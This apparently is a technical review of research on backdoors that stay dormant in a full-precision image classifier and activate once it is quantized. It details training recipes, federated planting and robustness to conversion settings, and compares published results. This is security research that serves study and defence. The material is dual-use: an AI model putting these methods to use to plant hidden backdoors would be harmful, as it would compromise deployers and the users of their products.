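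About 20 epochs of retraining were enough to make a single model fail at several bit widths. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 kept 93.2% accuracy at full precision but fell to 10.0%, the same as random guessing, at every bit width from 8 down to 4. MobileNetV2 fell from 92.0% to 10.0%. On Tiny ImageNet, 8-bit accuracy fell to 0.6% for VGG-16, 2.8% for MobileNetV2 and 8.9% for ResNet-18.

To make the model fail on one class, they applied the second term only to images of that class. On CIFAR-10, the 8-bit ResNet-18 misclassified every test image of the chosen class and still classified 92.4% of the others correctly. At 4 bits, accuracy on the other classes fell to 12.1%. The attack was less reliable on Tiny ImageNet, where 8-bit quantization cut accuracy on the chosen class from 92% to 12% in VGG-16 but left it unchanged in ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2.

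The narrowest attack targets one image and gives it a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The loss adds one term for that image per bit width, l(g_b(x), t). Hong and colleagues repeated this with ten CIFAR-10 images, one from each class. At 8 bits the attack succeeded for all ten images in VGG-16 and for nine in ResNet-18, although two of the ten already had the wrong label in the full-precision ResNet-18. In MobileNetV2 it succeeded for one image at 8 bits and all ten at 4 bits.

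The table compares these attacks with the backdoor for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Overall accuracy, 32 → 8 bits | Effect the attacker wants, 32 → 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy collapse | 93.2% → 10.0% | The same |
| Failure on one class | 92.5% → 83.2% | Accuracy on that class: 98.9% → 0.0% |
| Wrong label for one image | 93.2% → 93.3% | Successful in 2 of 10 cases → 9 of 10 |
| Backdoor | 93.3% → 91.4% | Attack success rate: 11.3% → 99.2% |

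Any accuracy test after conversion would expose the collapse, so the broken model would be unlikely to reach customers. The attacker could still cause trouble, since the deployer would have to find another model and might blame the conversion tool.

The failure on one class would also stand out on CIFAR-10, because each class makes up a tenth of the test set and the nine-point loss is far more than 8-bit conversion normally causes. It would be easy to miss with 200 classes, because each class is only 0.5% of the test images and even a complete failure on one would lower overall accuracy by at most half a point. The 8-bit VGG-16 for Tiny ImageNet lost only 0.7 points in total while failing on most images of the chosen class. A deployer would find the failure by measuring accuracy for each class separately.

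Neither kind of test would reveal the attack on one image at 8 bits, unless that image was in the test set and someone looked at its label. At 4 bits the attack was sometimes much less selective. ResNet-18 gave all ten chosen images the wrong label, but its overall accuracy fell to 10.9%, compared with 84.7% for a clean network, probably because it had learned to give the attacker's label to almost every image.

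An attacker who can't add anything to a picture might prefer this last attack to a backdoor. However, the attacker must know the picture in advance, and the experiment tested the exact image used in training, so it doesn't show that a new photograph of the same object would get the wrong label.

### Planting the backdoor through federated learning

All of these attacks assume that the attacker supplies the finished model. Hong and colleagues also tried an attack in federated learning, where the attacker has less control. A central server sends the current model to a group of participants, who each train it on private data, and the server combines the changes they send back. Many such systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined change. This protects the participants' privacy but also prevents the server from spotting a suspicious change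 from one participant.

In the experiment, 100 simulated participants trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, each with 500 images of its own. The attacker controlled five of the participants. The server picked ten participants at random in every round, so about 42% of the rounds included at least one of these five. They trained normally for about 2,000 rounds, until the model had reached a stable accuracy. Then they began computing their changes to the model with the attack losses, using only their own images.

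Over the next 350 rounds, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-bit version of the shared model rose from about 20% to 81%. At full precision, the rate stayed below 20% and accuracy stayed above 78%. In a separate run with the loss that reduces accuracy, the model's 4-bit accuracy fell from 44% to 26%.

So a small minority can plant a backdoor of this kind without controlling the whole model. But even before the attack, the 4-bit version's accuracy was only 44%, a little over half of the model's full-precision accuracy, and a deployer who measured that would have been unlikely to use it. The result would matter more at 8 bits, where conversion barely reduces a clean AlexNet's accuracy, but the success rates that Hong and colleagues cite are for 4 bits.

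The setting also favored the attacker in other ways. Every participant had an equally large random share of the same dataset, whereas real users' data differ in amount and kind. The attackers made up five of the 100 participants, a share that would require 50,000 devices in a network of a million phones. They were also still taking part when the experiment ended. Further rounds of honest training might have removed the backdoor, since retraining a whole backdoored model on clean images did so in the research group's other tests.

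## How was the attack made reliable on TensorFlow Lite?

Tian and colleagues and Hong and colleagues trained the full-precision model and its quantized versions at the same time. Ma, Qiu and colleagues first tried this too, but it failed, as they report in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Models* (2021), the first version of their paper on TensorFlow Lite. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four equally weighted loss terms, similar to those of Tian and colleagues. After about 50 epochs, the int8 model's accuracy on clean images fell and then kept swinging widely. Its attack success rate began to rise at about the same time, but swung just as widely and didn't settle at a high level. The group found no good point to stop training, because accuracy and attack success were not high at the same time.

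Ma and colleagues attribute the instability to a conflict between the terms of the loss, which use different labels for a triggered image in the full-precision model f and the quantized model g. The instability probably arises because every training step changes both models. An update that corrects f pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, changing each one's integer value by one. The straight-through estimator leaves these jumps out of the gradient, so the update also changes g in unintended ways. The next update corrects g but disturbs f again.

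The only evidence for the failure is a single training curve, which doesn't show that the four-term loss can't work. Tian and colleagues used the same equal weights on the same network and dataset. They succeeded when they simulated rounding only in the later layers, but often failed when they simulated it in every layer. Ma and colleagues attacked every layer in all their experiments, so their failure is consistent with Tian and colleagues' all-layer results. In a later version of their paper, Ma and colleagues call one-stage training inefficient and unstable, and no longer say that it did not succeed.

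### Training an ordinary backdoor first

The two-stage attack avoids the conflict by pursuing the two goals one after the other. In the first stage, the attacker trains an ordinary backdoor that already works at full precision, so f and g can both learn the target class for triggered images. Ma and colleagues found 500 altered images enough for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The quantized model needs no special treatment, because an ordinary backdoor usually survives 8-bit conversion. At the end of this stage, the attacker already has the quantized network that the victim will run, so the rest of the training only has to change f.

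The first stage also prepares the weights for the second. A weight that lies close to a rounding boundary is a risk, because a slight change could give it a different integer. Ma and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that moves weights toward the middle of their rounding intervals:

extra loss = −average of (0.5 − d)²

Here d is the distance between a scaled weight (the weight divided by its scale) and the nearest integer, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. A scaled weight on a rounding boundary (d = 0.5) contributes 0 to the loss and one exactly on an integer (d = 0) contributes −0.25, so training can lower the loss by moving scaled weights toward integers. With the earlier scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.537 is 26.85 steps, so d is 0.15 and the contribution is −0.1225. Moving the weight to 0.5396, or 26.98 steps, lowers the contribution to about −0.23.

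The term's slope with respect to d is proportional to 1 − 2d, so it pushes hardest on weights that are already near an integer and hardly at all on weights next to a boundary, which most need to move. Some weights may therefore stay near a boundary.

### Removing the backdoor from the full-precision model only

In the second stage, the attacker shows f the triggered images with their true labels, along with ordinary clean images. Plain retraining of this kind would remove the backdoor from f, but it could also remove it from g. To prevent that, Ma and colleagues add a penalty:

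loss = error of f on clean and triggered images + λ × (change in the integers + change in the scales)

Both changes are squared differences from the values at the end of the first stage, and λ is 1. The group also sets hard limits through projected gradient descent, which moves any value that leaves its permitted range back to the edge after each update. Each scaled weight must stay less than 0.5 from its value at the end of the first stage, and the scales cannot change.

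Suppose the first stage leaves a weight at 0.54, which is 27 steps of 0.02. The weight may then move between 0.53 and 0.55, or 26.5 and 27.5 steps. If removing the backdoor from f requires a smaller weight, the updates might lower it to 0.533. That is 26.65 steps, which still rounds to 27, so f changes but g does not. If another update lowers the weight to 0.526, or 26.3 steps, the converter would round it to 26, so the projection moves it back to just above 0.53. Across millions of weights, these small shifts are enough to make f ignore the trigger, and the deployer's converter reverses all of them when it rounds the weights.

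The example works because the weight starts on an integer. If it starts at 0.537, or 26.85 steps, the permitted range runs from 26.35 to 27.35, and a weight that ends at 26.4 steps would round to 26 instead of 27. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the limit of 0.5 guarantees unchanged integers only in an "ideal situation" where the first stage has already moved the weights close to integers. They could have avoided this assumption by centering each range on the integer instead of the starting weight, so that every weight rounding to 27 had to stay between 26.5 and 27.5. The approximation did little damage in practice. In their nine main models, the attack success rate after conversion was at most one point below f's rate at the end of the first stage.

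The scales need a stricter limit because a slight change in one scale can alter the integers of many weights, especially the larger ones.

Ma and colleagues tested these limits on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 by tracking the int8 model's attack success rate while f unlearned the backdoor. The rate stayed high only when they limited both the weights and the scales. Otherwise it fell during training, even with the penalty in the loss. The penalty takes effect only after an integer has changed, whereas the projection stops a weight before its integer changes. The extra term from the first stage made the success rate curve smoother. The test covers one network on one dataset, so it doesn't show how much each limit matters elsewhere.

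### Running an int8 model on a PC

TensorFlow Lite's int8 models took about 6 seconds per image on the group's computer, which had an Intel i7 processor and an Nvidia RTX 3070 graphics card. At that speed, the 100 epochs they planned for CIFAR-10 would have taken almost a year. Their emulator cut this to a little over three hours.

The emulator follows the standard conversion rules, so it uses the same integers as TensorFlow Lite but stores them as 32-bit floats. A 32-bit float can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly. Most sums inside these networks should stay well below that, so the emulator should closely match the real int8 model.

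Ma and colleagues say they needed this speed to calculate the loss, but this applies only to their one-stage attempt, which had to run g on every batch of images. As written in the paper, the losses of the two-stage attack require running only f on images. For g, they compare integers and scales, which requires rounding the weights but not running the quantized network. In this final attack, the emulator is mainly useful for checking whether the backdoor still works. At 6 seconds per image, checking the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 once would have taken almost 17 hours. Someone repeating the two-stage attack could skip the emulator by using only the rounding rule during training and testing the finished model on a phone.

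### Results for nine models

Ma and colleagues attacked VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The trigger was a white 6-by-6-pixel square in the bottom right corner. The table gives all results in percent. "Before removal" and "after removal" refer to the end of the first and second stages, respectively.

| Dataset and network | Clean model, 32-bit accuracy | Backdoored model, 32-bit accuracy | 32-bit attack success, before removal | 32-bit attack success, after removal | Int8 accuracy | Int8 attack success |
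|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 99.69 | 99.27 | 100.00 | 1.04 | 99.55 | 99.26 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 99.72 | 99.41 | 100.00 | 0.24 | 99.65 | 100.00 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 99.71 | 99.50 | 100.00 | 0.22 | 99.68 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.79 | 92.39 | 99.78 | 0.81 | 92.08 | 99.35 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.44 | 93.93 | 99.81 | 0.63 | 93.47 | 99.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.58 | 94.23 | 99.88 | 0.50 | 93.80 | 99.78 |
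| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 98.68 | 98.65 | 99.78 | 0.41 | 98.85 | 98.79 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.84 | 98.67 | 99.88 | 0.25 | 98.68 | 99.84 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 99.15 | 98.65 | 99.81 | 0.27 | 99.11 | 99.52 |

All nine models meet the four conditions for a hidden backdoor almost perfectly. The trigger works on about 1% of images or fewer at full precision and on at least 98.8% after conversion. The full-precision rate is close to what ordinary mistakes would produce. A clean ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 put 0.44% of triggered images in the target class, compared with 0.63% for the backdoored ResNet-18 here.

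The backdoored models' accuracy at full precision is at most half a percentage point below that of the clean model. On CIFAR-10 it is slightly higher, perhaps because the second stage gives the network additional training. On MNIST and GTSRB, the backdoored models become slightly more accurate when the deployer quantizes them. This may be because the second stage retrains f but leaves g unchanged, so unlearning the backdoor can lower only f's accuracy.

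Conversion changed accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points for the clean models and by up to 0.46 for the backdoored ones. The larger change is a faint sign of the attack, but on CIFAR-10 a change of 0.46 points is only 46 images out of 10,000, which is unlikely to worry a deployer.

### Is it more reliable than the earlier attacks?

In the later version of their paper, Ma and colleagues list the worst result for each of four attacks: 98.8% for their own, 82.7% for Tian and colleagues', 82.0% for QUASI and 30.8% for Hong and colleagues'. These figures come from different networks and datasets, so they aren't a direct comparison of the attacks. The 82.7%, for example, comes from the distilled attack on MobileNet. Ma and colleagues report no results for MobileNet, and they didn't train f to imitate a clean model.

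The two groups share four combinations of network and dataset. On these, the standard attack of Tian and colleagues did about as well as the two-stage attack:

| Dataset and network | Ma and colleagues | Tian and colleagues, standard | Tian and colleagues, distilled (journal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.4% | 99.8% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 88.4% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 98.8% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
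| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Even here the conditions differ. According to Li and colleagues, Tian and colleagues used a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels, a quarter of the area of the square in the two-stage attack, and a larger trigger is probably easier for a network to learn. The conversion tools differ too. Ma and colleagues also say incorrectly that Tian and colleagues attacked only the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, when the attack covered the whole last group of blocks.

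The 30.8% for Hong and colleagues comes from their VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the only setting where their backdoor failed at 8 bits. They had prepared that model for several bit widths, while Ma and colleagues needed their backdoor to work at only one. Hong and colleagues also used a smaller trigger, 4 by 4 pixels. The failure is still a weakness, since an attacker with a VGG-16 would have had more success with the two-stage method.

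Ma and colleagues found one-stage training unstable, and they suggest that the attacks of Hong and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues are probably just as unstable, because the losses are similar. They have no repeated runs to support this.

Ma and colleagues report that ten repetitions of their own attack showed "negligible" variance, but they give neither a standard deviation nor the individual results. They define repetitions as runs with the same settings. Tian and colleagues chose a new target class for each run, so their standard deviations also include any differences between classes.

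A test of a backdoor detector in the appendix gives better evidence of reliability. Ma and colleagues used the two-stage attack to train 20 VGG-16 models for it on each of the three datasets. They report that the attack success rate was below 1% at full precision and always above 99% after quantization. If every run had the same chance of failing, 60 successes in a row would put that chance below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Two of the VGG-16 models in the main table fall just outside these limits, with success rates of 1.04% on MNIST before conversion and 98.79% on GTSRB after it, but neither result is close to the collapse that Tian and colleagues saw in some runs. Ma and colleagues report no comparable series of runs for the two ResNets.

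### An independent comparison

Li and colleagues ran all three attacks in 2024 to test their defense, EFRAP. Their results without any defense are the closest to a fair comparison, because they used the same network, ResNet-18, and excluded images of the target class from every attack success rate. They ran each experiment at least three times. But they kept each attack's original trigger size and number of epochs. They also worked in PyTorch, so the comparison doesn't test TensorFlow Lite.

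Li and colleagues had trouble reproducing the two-stage attack. With the published settings, which include 100 epochs for the first stage, they tried more than five times and reached only 86.4% accuracy at full precision on CIFAR-10, where Ma and colleagues had reported 93.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, Li and colleagues got 35.5%, while clean models reach about 58%. A buyer would probably reject either model. When they extended the first stage to 400 epochs, accuracy rose to normal levels on both datasets, so 100 epochs were probably too few for the network to finish learning.

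The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent. For Tian and colleagues' attack, Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each bit width.

| Dataset | Attack | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tian and colleagues, 8-bit model | 91.5 / 1.3 | 88.6 / 99.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Tian and colleagues, 4-bit model | 93.7 / 1.3 | – | 90.3 / 99.5 |
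| CIFAR-10 | Hong and colleagues | 93.2 / 2.2 | 91.7 / 99.2 | 88.6 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and colleagues, 100 epochs | 86.4 / 2.7 | 85.2 / 99.1 | 81.3 / 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and colleagues, 400 epochs | 93.0 / 3.2 | 92.5 / 97.4 | 89.8 / 96.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Tian and colleagues, 8-bit model | 57.1 / 0.8 | 56.3 / 99.8 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Tian and colleagues, 4-bit model | 56.9 / 1.4 | – | 50.4 / 98.3 |
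| Tiny ImageNet | Hong and colleagues | 55.8 / 2.2 | 54.6 / 99.3 | 44.2 / 98.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ma and colleagues, 400 epochs | 58.5 / 0.9 | 55.9 / 96.8 | 47.0 / 96.4 |

All three attacks work at both bit widths, with small differences in success rate. The two-stage attack, which Li and colleagues call the state of the art, has the lowest success rate on both datasets at both bit widths. The one-stage attacks were also stable in these tests. Li and colleagues report standard deviations that are usually below two points, and an average above 99% over three runs is only possible if no run failed. The general claim that one-stage training is unreliable therefore doesn't hold for ResNet-18, though it could still be unreliable on other networks.

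The two-stage attack compares better on clean accuracy. With the longer first stage, its 8-bit CIFAR-10 model was the most accurate of the three, at 92.5%. The 8-bit model from Tian and colleagues' attack lost almost three percentage points in conversion, compared with at most half a point in their own experiments.

With the longer first stage, however, the backdoor was less well hidden at full precision. Ma and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0.63%, but Li and colleagues give 3.2% in one table and 9.2% in another, and one of these is presumably a misprint.

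Ma and colleagues designed their attack for 8 bits, but it also worked at 4 bits. Li and colleagues list one full-precision model for both bit widths, which suggests that they did not train another for 4 bits. The second stage moves each weight by at most half an 8-bit step. A 4-bit step over the same range is 18 times as wide, so if the weights were evenly spread, fewer than 3% of them would cross a 4-bit boundary. Rounding the published model to 4 bits would then give almost the same model as rounding the first-stage model, which contains an ordinary backdoor. The attack therefore works at 4 bits if that ordinary backdoor survives the coarser rounding. It did here, but when Hong and colleagues trained an ordinary backdoor into a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 4-bit rounding cut its success rate to 34.9%.

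Li and colleagues may have copied some of their figures from the original paper by Hong and colleagues instead of measuring them independently. Their 4-bit results for Hong and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 match that paper to the last published digit, in both accuracy and attack success, for ResNet-18 and for MobileNetV2 (79.8% accuracy and 99.9% attack success for the latter). New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce all four numbers exactly.

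## Does the backdoor survive other compression settings?

After the attacker publishes the model f, the deployer decides how to compress it. The deployer may calibrate it with images the attacker didn't expect, pick a different conversion mode, use a separate scale for each filter, or use a converter designed to preserve more accuracy. Each choice changes the compressed model g, and the attacker has prepared f for only some of them.

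### Calibration images

Tian and colleagues converted their backdoored models with three sets of 1,000 calibration images. The first set came from the model's own training data. The second came from a similar dataset, either CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes) for the CIFAR-10 models or Chinese traffic signs for the GTSRB models. The third contained photographs of house numbers, unrelated to either task. The table gives average attack success rates in percent for training images / similar images / house numbers.

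| Dataset and network | Standard attack | Distilled attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.8 / 97.7 / 61.7 | 99.7 / 99.7 / 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.1 / 98.0 / 63.5 | 80.0 / 78.9 / 68.7 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 98.4 / 97.3 / 68.4 | 99.8 / 99.8 / 96.1 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 99.8 / 99.7 / 76.0 | 88.1 / 79.4 / 56.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100.0 / 100.0 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 99.9 / 98.9 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 96.6 / 81.2 / 88.7 | 73.9 / 60.4 / 67.8 |

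Similar images made little difference on CIFAR-10 but a noticeable difference in some GTSRB models. With house numbers, the distilled attack's average fell to between 56.5% and 98.9%, depending on the model. The standard attack, which had been more reliable, lost 30 to 38 points on CIFAR-10, while the distilled attack lost only 4 to 11. On GTSRB, neither attack was clearly more robust. Results again varied widely between runs. The 61.7% average for VGG-16 has a standard deviation of 35.5 points, so some of the five models kept most of their backdoor while others lost most of it.

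Clean accuracy changed by only about 0.1 points between the three calibration sets, so the model would look normal to a deployer who calibrated with images of house numbers, whether or not the backdoor had survived.

The calibration images can matter even though the attack relies on the rounding of weights, because they determine the range of activations that the converter covers. Suppose a layer's activations reach 5.1 on these images, so the converter sets a scale of 0.02 and covers 0 to 5.1. If the trigger later pushes an activation to 8, the device clips it to 5.1. This weakens a backdoor that depends on such a large value, while ordinary images, which rarely exceed the range, keep their labels. Calibration images with unusually large activations would instead widen the steps and make all rounding coarser. That should also reduce clean accuracy, which hardly moved, so clipping is the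 more likely explanation. Tian and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Ma and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with 100 images in each calibration set. The attack success rate was 99.99% with CIFAR-10 images, 99.70% with CIFAR-100 images and 100% with German traffic signs. Clean accuracy was 92.7%, 91.4% and 90.9%, respectively. They conclude that their attack, unlike that of Tian and colleagues, is insensitive to the calibration set.

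For this network, the two groups disagree only about unrelated images, since the standard attack also reached 98.0% with CIFAR-100. But the groups used different unrelated images, and neither tried the other's. Ma and colleagues also used a larger trigger and a different converter, and they report results for only one network, without repeated runs.

The training methods may still explain part of the gap. The two-stage attack starts from an ordinary backdoor, whereas in the one-stage attack g must learn to respond to the trigger while f, which has almost the same weights, learns to ignore it. Producing different outputs from such similar weights may require unusually large activations, which a narrow calibration range would clip. Measuring the activations of models from both attacks on triggered images would test this.

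Deployers are unlikely to choose house numbers, which serve as a stress test. Most have at least some pictures of the kind their product will classify, and the backdoor usually survives when they use those.

### Conversion modes and backends

Ma and colleagues prepared their models for TensorFlow Lite's full integer mode, then converted them in two other ways. One was dynamic-range quantization, which needs no calibration images, and the other used int8 weights with 16-bit integer activations. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

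| Network | Full integer | Dynamic range | 16-bit activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.35% | 99.40% | 99.38% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.71% | 99.71% | 99.71% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.78% | 99.81% | 99.80% |

The rates differ by at most 0.05 points, because all three modes produce the same integer weights and vary only the precision or range of the activations. 16-bit activations can take 256 times as many values as 8-bit ones, which removes nearly all their rounding error. The backdoor worked just as well without that error, which is good evidence that it resides in the weights. Because the modes share these weights, an attack that succeeds in one will probably succeed in the others, so the three columns are not fully independent evidence.

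PyTorch has separate backends for PC processors (fbgemm) and the ARM processors in phones (qnnpack). Ma and colleagues used both to convert a backdoored VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 0.7% at full precision, 99.51% with fbgemm and 99.52% with qnnpack. This is a somewhat harder test than the TensorFlow Lite modes, since the two backends quantize weights differently, but it covers only one network. Tian and colleagues' code also supports both backends.

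### Float16

Ma and colleagues mention TensorFlow Lite's float16 option but did not test it. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report float16 results.

A backdoor prepared for int8 should stay dormant in float16 because float16 rounding is much finer. It changes the earlier weight of 0.537 to about 0.5371, and it moves any weight between 0.5 and 1 by at most 0.00024. Int8 rounding with a scale of 0.02 can move a weight by up to 0.01, about 40 times as much. The ratio is even larger for smaller weights because floating-point numbers are closer together near zero.

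An attacker could instead train a backdoor specifically for float16. The bound of Evans and Tanner doesn't rule this out. For a ResNet-18 whose 11 million weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the vector of float16 rounding errors would have a length of roughly 0.014, which is above the threshold of about 0.003 calculated earlier from their figures for one triggered image. But exceeding the threshold only means that a label could change, and finding weights that exploit such small errors might be much harder than at 8 bits.

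### One scale per layer or one per filter

Hong and colleagues trained models for per-layer scales and quantized them with per-channel scales, and vice versa. They report this experiment only for the attack that destroys accuracy without a trigger, so the table gives clean accuracy at 8 bits. A low figure means the attack worked.

| Network | No attack | Trained per layer: converted per layer / per channel | Trained per channel: converted per layer / per channel |
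|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.2% | 22.3% / 80.9% | 10.0% / 13.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.6% | 19.4% / 82.5% | 10.6% / 11.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 10.0% / 93.2% | 10.2% / 10.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 10.0% / 10.0% | 10.0% / 10.0% |

The accuracy of models trained for per-channel scales collapsed under both per-channel and per-layer conversion. Models trained for per-layer scales kept almost all their accuracy under per-channel conversion in three of the four networks. The fourth, MobileNetV2, collapsed in every case. Hong and colleagues summarize these results as an attack that transfers only from per-channel to per-layer scales. That summary does not hold for MobileNetV2, or at 4 bits, where per-channel conversion reduced the models trained for per-layer scales to between 10% and 30% accuracy. Transfer from per-channel to per-layer scales was also imperfect at lower bit widths. The ResNet-18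 trained for per-channel scales kept 78.7% accuracy under per-layer conversion at 7 bits.

Per-channel scales can undo an attack because they shrink the rounding errors the attack relies on. In the earlier filter, whose weights lie within ±0.04, a weight of 0.027 rounds to 0.02 under the layer's shared scale, an error of 0.007. With the filter's own scale, the error falls to about 0.0001. The converted model then stays close to f, which behaves normally.

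In the opposite direction, the errors usually grow, because the shared scale depends on the largest weight in the layer and is therefore never smaller than the scale any single filter would get. A network trained to fail under small errors may well fail under larger ones too, even if they point in other directions.

That reasoning applies to an attack on accuracy but may not apply to a backdoor, which needs errors that redirect predictions for triggered images without changing those for clean ones. The group's measurements of the Hessian trace, which indicates how sharply the loss curves when the weights change, support this distinction. The trace averaged 124 for a clean ResNet-18, 12,451 after the attack on accuracy and 907 after the backdoor attack, though it varied widely between runs. The attack on accuracy makes a network far more fragile than the backdoor does, so its transfer from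 per-channel to per-layer scales is little evidence that a backdoor would transfer too.

Hong and colleagues point out that PyTorch and TensorFlow use per-channel scales by default, so an attacker can train for those. But the researchers' main experiments used per-layer scales, so their 8-bit success rates come from a conversion that many deployers would not choose.

### Converters that reduce quantization error

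Some converters do more than set the scale from the largest value. Hong and colleagues tried three of them on their backdoored ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10:

- OCS splits channels that contain unusually large weights, so that the layer can use a smaller scale.
- ACIQ limits the influence of unusually large activations.
- OMSE chooses the scales that minimize the squared error in both weights and activations.

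With OCS and ACIQ, the attack success rate was about 99% at 8 bits and 71% at 4 bits. OMSE cut it to about 25%, apparently at 8 bits, since the paper has no 4-bit results for this method. When the researchers turned off OMSE's clipping of activations, the rate rose to 88%. They conclude that the backdoor does not depend on outliers among the weights but may depend on outliers among the activations. This fits the explanation that unsuitable calibration images weaken a backdoor by clipping it.

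The paper's appendix contradicts some of these figures. With ACIQ at 8 bits, the ResNet-18's attack success rate is 99.4% in the main text's table but 12.0% in the appendix, which would make the backdoor practically dormant. At 4 bits, the rate is 74.4% in the table and 96.0% in the appendix. The appendix gives similarly low 8-bit rates for AlexNet (10.2%) and MobileNetV2 (5.5%), while ordinary backdoors in the same three networks still succeed on at least 92.5% of triggered images.

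A difference in scales could explain the conflict. The group used per-channel scales with ACIQ, but the full-precision success rates in the appendix are identical to those of the backdoored models they had trained for per-layer scales. A backdoor trained for per-layer scales but tested with per-channel ones should stay dormant at 8 bits and activate at 4, as the attack on accuracy did. The model in the main text has a slightly different full-precision rate (12.8% instead of 11.3%), so it is probably a different model, perhaps trained for per-channel scales. If so, the appendix shows that a mismatch in scales can stop a backdoor at 8 bits as well. However, ACIQ also clips activations, so the mismatch may not be the only cause.

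The appendix also lists 97.7% for OMSE at 8 bits, but the main text gives 25%. The appendix row looks like a misprint, so the main text's figure is more reliable. The row's VGG-16 entries, 83.7% for the ordinary backdoor and 85.6% for the quantization-conditioned one, almost exactly match the clean accuracy of those two models, and the MobileNetV2 entries follow the same pattern.

ACIQ is the most relevant of the three for a deployer who wants a 4-bit model. It kept a clean ResNet-18 at 91.5% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for simple rounding and 36.7% for OCS. The two tables give different success rates for the backdoor under 4-bit ACIQ, but in both it works on most triggered images.

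Hong and colleagues also tested a converter that uses the Hessian to measure how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights. They write in their introduction that it "provides some resilience" against the attacks, but they say the opposite in their results section. Their measurement supports the latter, since a ResNet-18 prepared for the attack on accuracy fell to 9% accuracy at 4 bits, while the converter can reach 93% with a clean network. They report no test of the backdoor with this converter, so their results don't establish whether a backdoor would survive it.

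More recent work still focuses on simple rounding. Yang and colleagues assume that the deployer rounds every weight to the nearest integer. They leave out adaptive rounding, which chooses whether to round each weight up or down to preserve accuracy, and stochastic rounding, which makes that choice partly at random. Either method would change the rounding errors an attacker had planned.

### A different pruning rule

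Tian and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives pruning when the deployer ranks filters by a different rule from the one the attacker prepared for. The attacker had used the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the deployer used the square root of the sum of their squares. The backdoor remained effective in both the standard and the distilled attack.

This is a mild change, because filters with small weights score low under either rule, so the tool will remove many of the same ones. A rule based on activations or on the effect of removing a filter could produce a very different selection. The group also kept the same automatic tool for dividing the pruning among the layers and left a wider comparison of tools and rules to future work.

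### Retraining only the last layer

Many users adapt a downloaded network to their own task before compressing it. They can do this with little compute by replacing the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class labels, and training only the new layer.

Hong and colleagues adapted compromised ResNet-18 models from Tiny ImageNet to CIFAR-10. They trained a new last layer for 10 epochs on a tenth of the training images and left the other layers unchanged. The attack that lowers accuracy after quantization survived almost intact. The adapted network's accuracy was about 74% at full precision but only 20% to 24% after quantization, while a network adapted from a clean model still reached 71% at 4 bits.

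The backdoor survived in an altered form. The attacker had trained the original model to put triggered images in class 0, but the adapted network put 70% of triggered test images in the class "bird", which makes up only 10% of the test set. This is plausible because the frozen layers still turn the trigger into the features of the old target class. The new last layer was not trained on that class, so it assigns those features to whichever new class they resemble most.

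An attacker would lose much of the benefit, since they could not choose the class and might not be able to predict it, but they could still cause errors on demand. The paper gives no corresponding figure for the adapted network at full precision, so the experiment doesn't show that the altered backdoor was still dormant before quantization. Retraining the whole network, by contrast, removed the backdoor in the group's tests.

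### Larger images, other networks and physical triggers

The three groups whose 2021 attacks became the model for later work reported tests only on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The usual ImageNet size is 224 by 224 pixels, which is 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. Yang and colleagues still used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet for their image experiments in 2026.

Ma and colleagues expect networks with more parameters to be more vulnerable. This is consistent with how rounding errors accumulate, since more parameters produce more errors, which can add up to a larger total. Their results can't confirm it, because the attack succeeded almost perfectly on ResNet-18, which left little room for a higher success rate on the larger ResNet-50, where it also succeeded almost perfectly.

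These three groups attacked only convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues include vision transformers in their experimental setup, with the same small images. QURA's success on transformers is weak evidence about a model that the victim converts with a non-malicious tool.

None of the three groups reports an attack on an object detector, which has to locate objects as well as name them. Ma and colleagues expect detection, image segmentation, audio and text models to be vulnerable too, but leave the tests to future work. This is reasonable, since converters also round the weights of these models. But a detector makes many predictions for each picture, and the attacker would have to keep all of them normal at full precision.

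The three papers also report no tests with physical triggers, although Ma and colleagues mention colored glasses as a possible trigger for face recognition. The BadNets experiment with a Post-it note shows that an ordinary backdoor can respond to a real object, and the similar backdoor in a quantized model may do so too. Hiding such a backdoor could be harder, because the full-precision model would have to ignore the sticker at every distance, angle and brightness, after training that may have covered only some of them.

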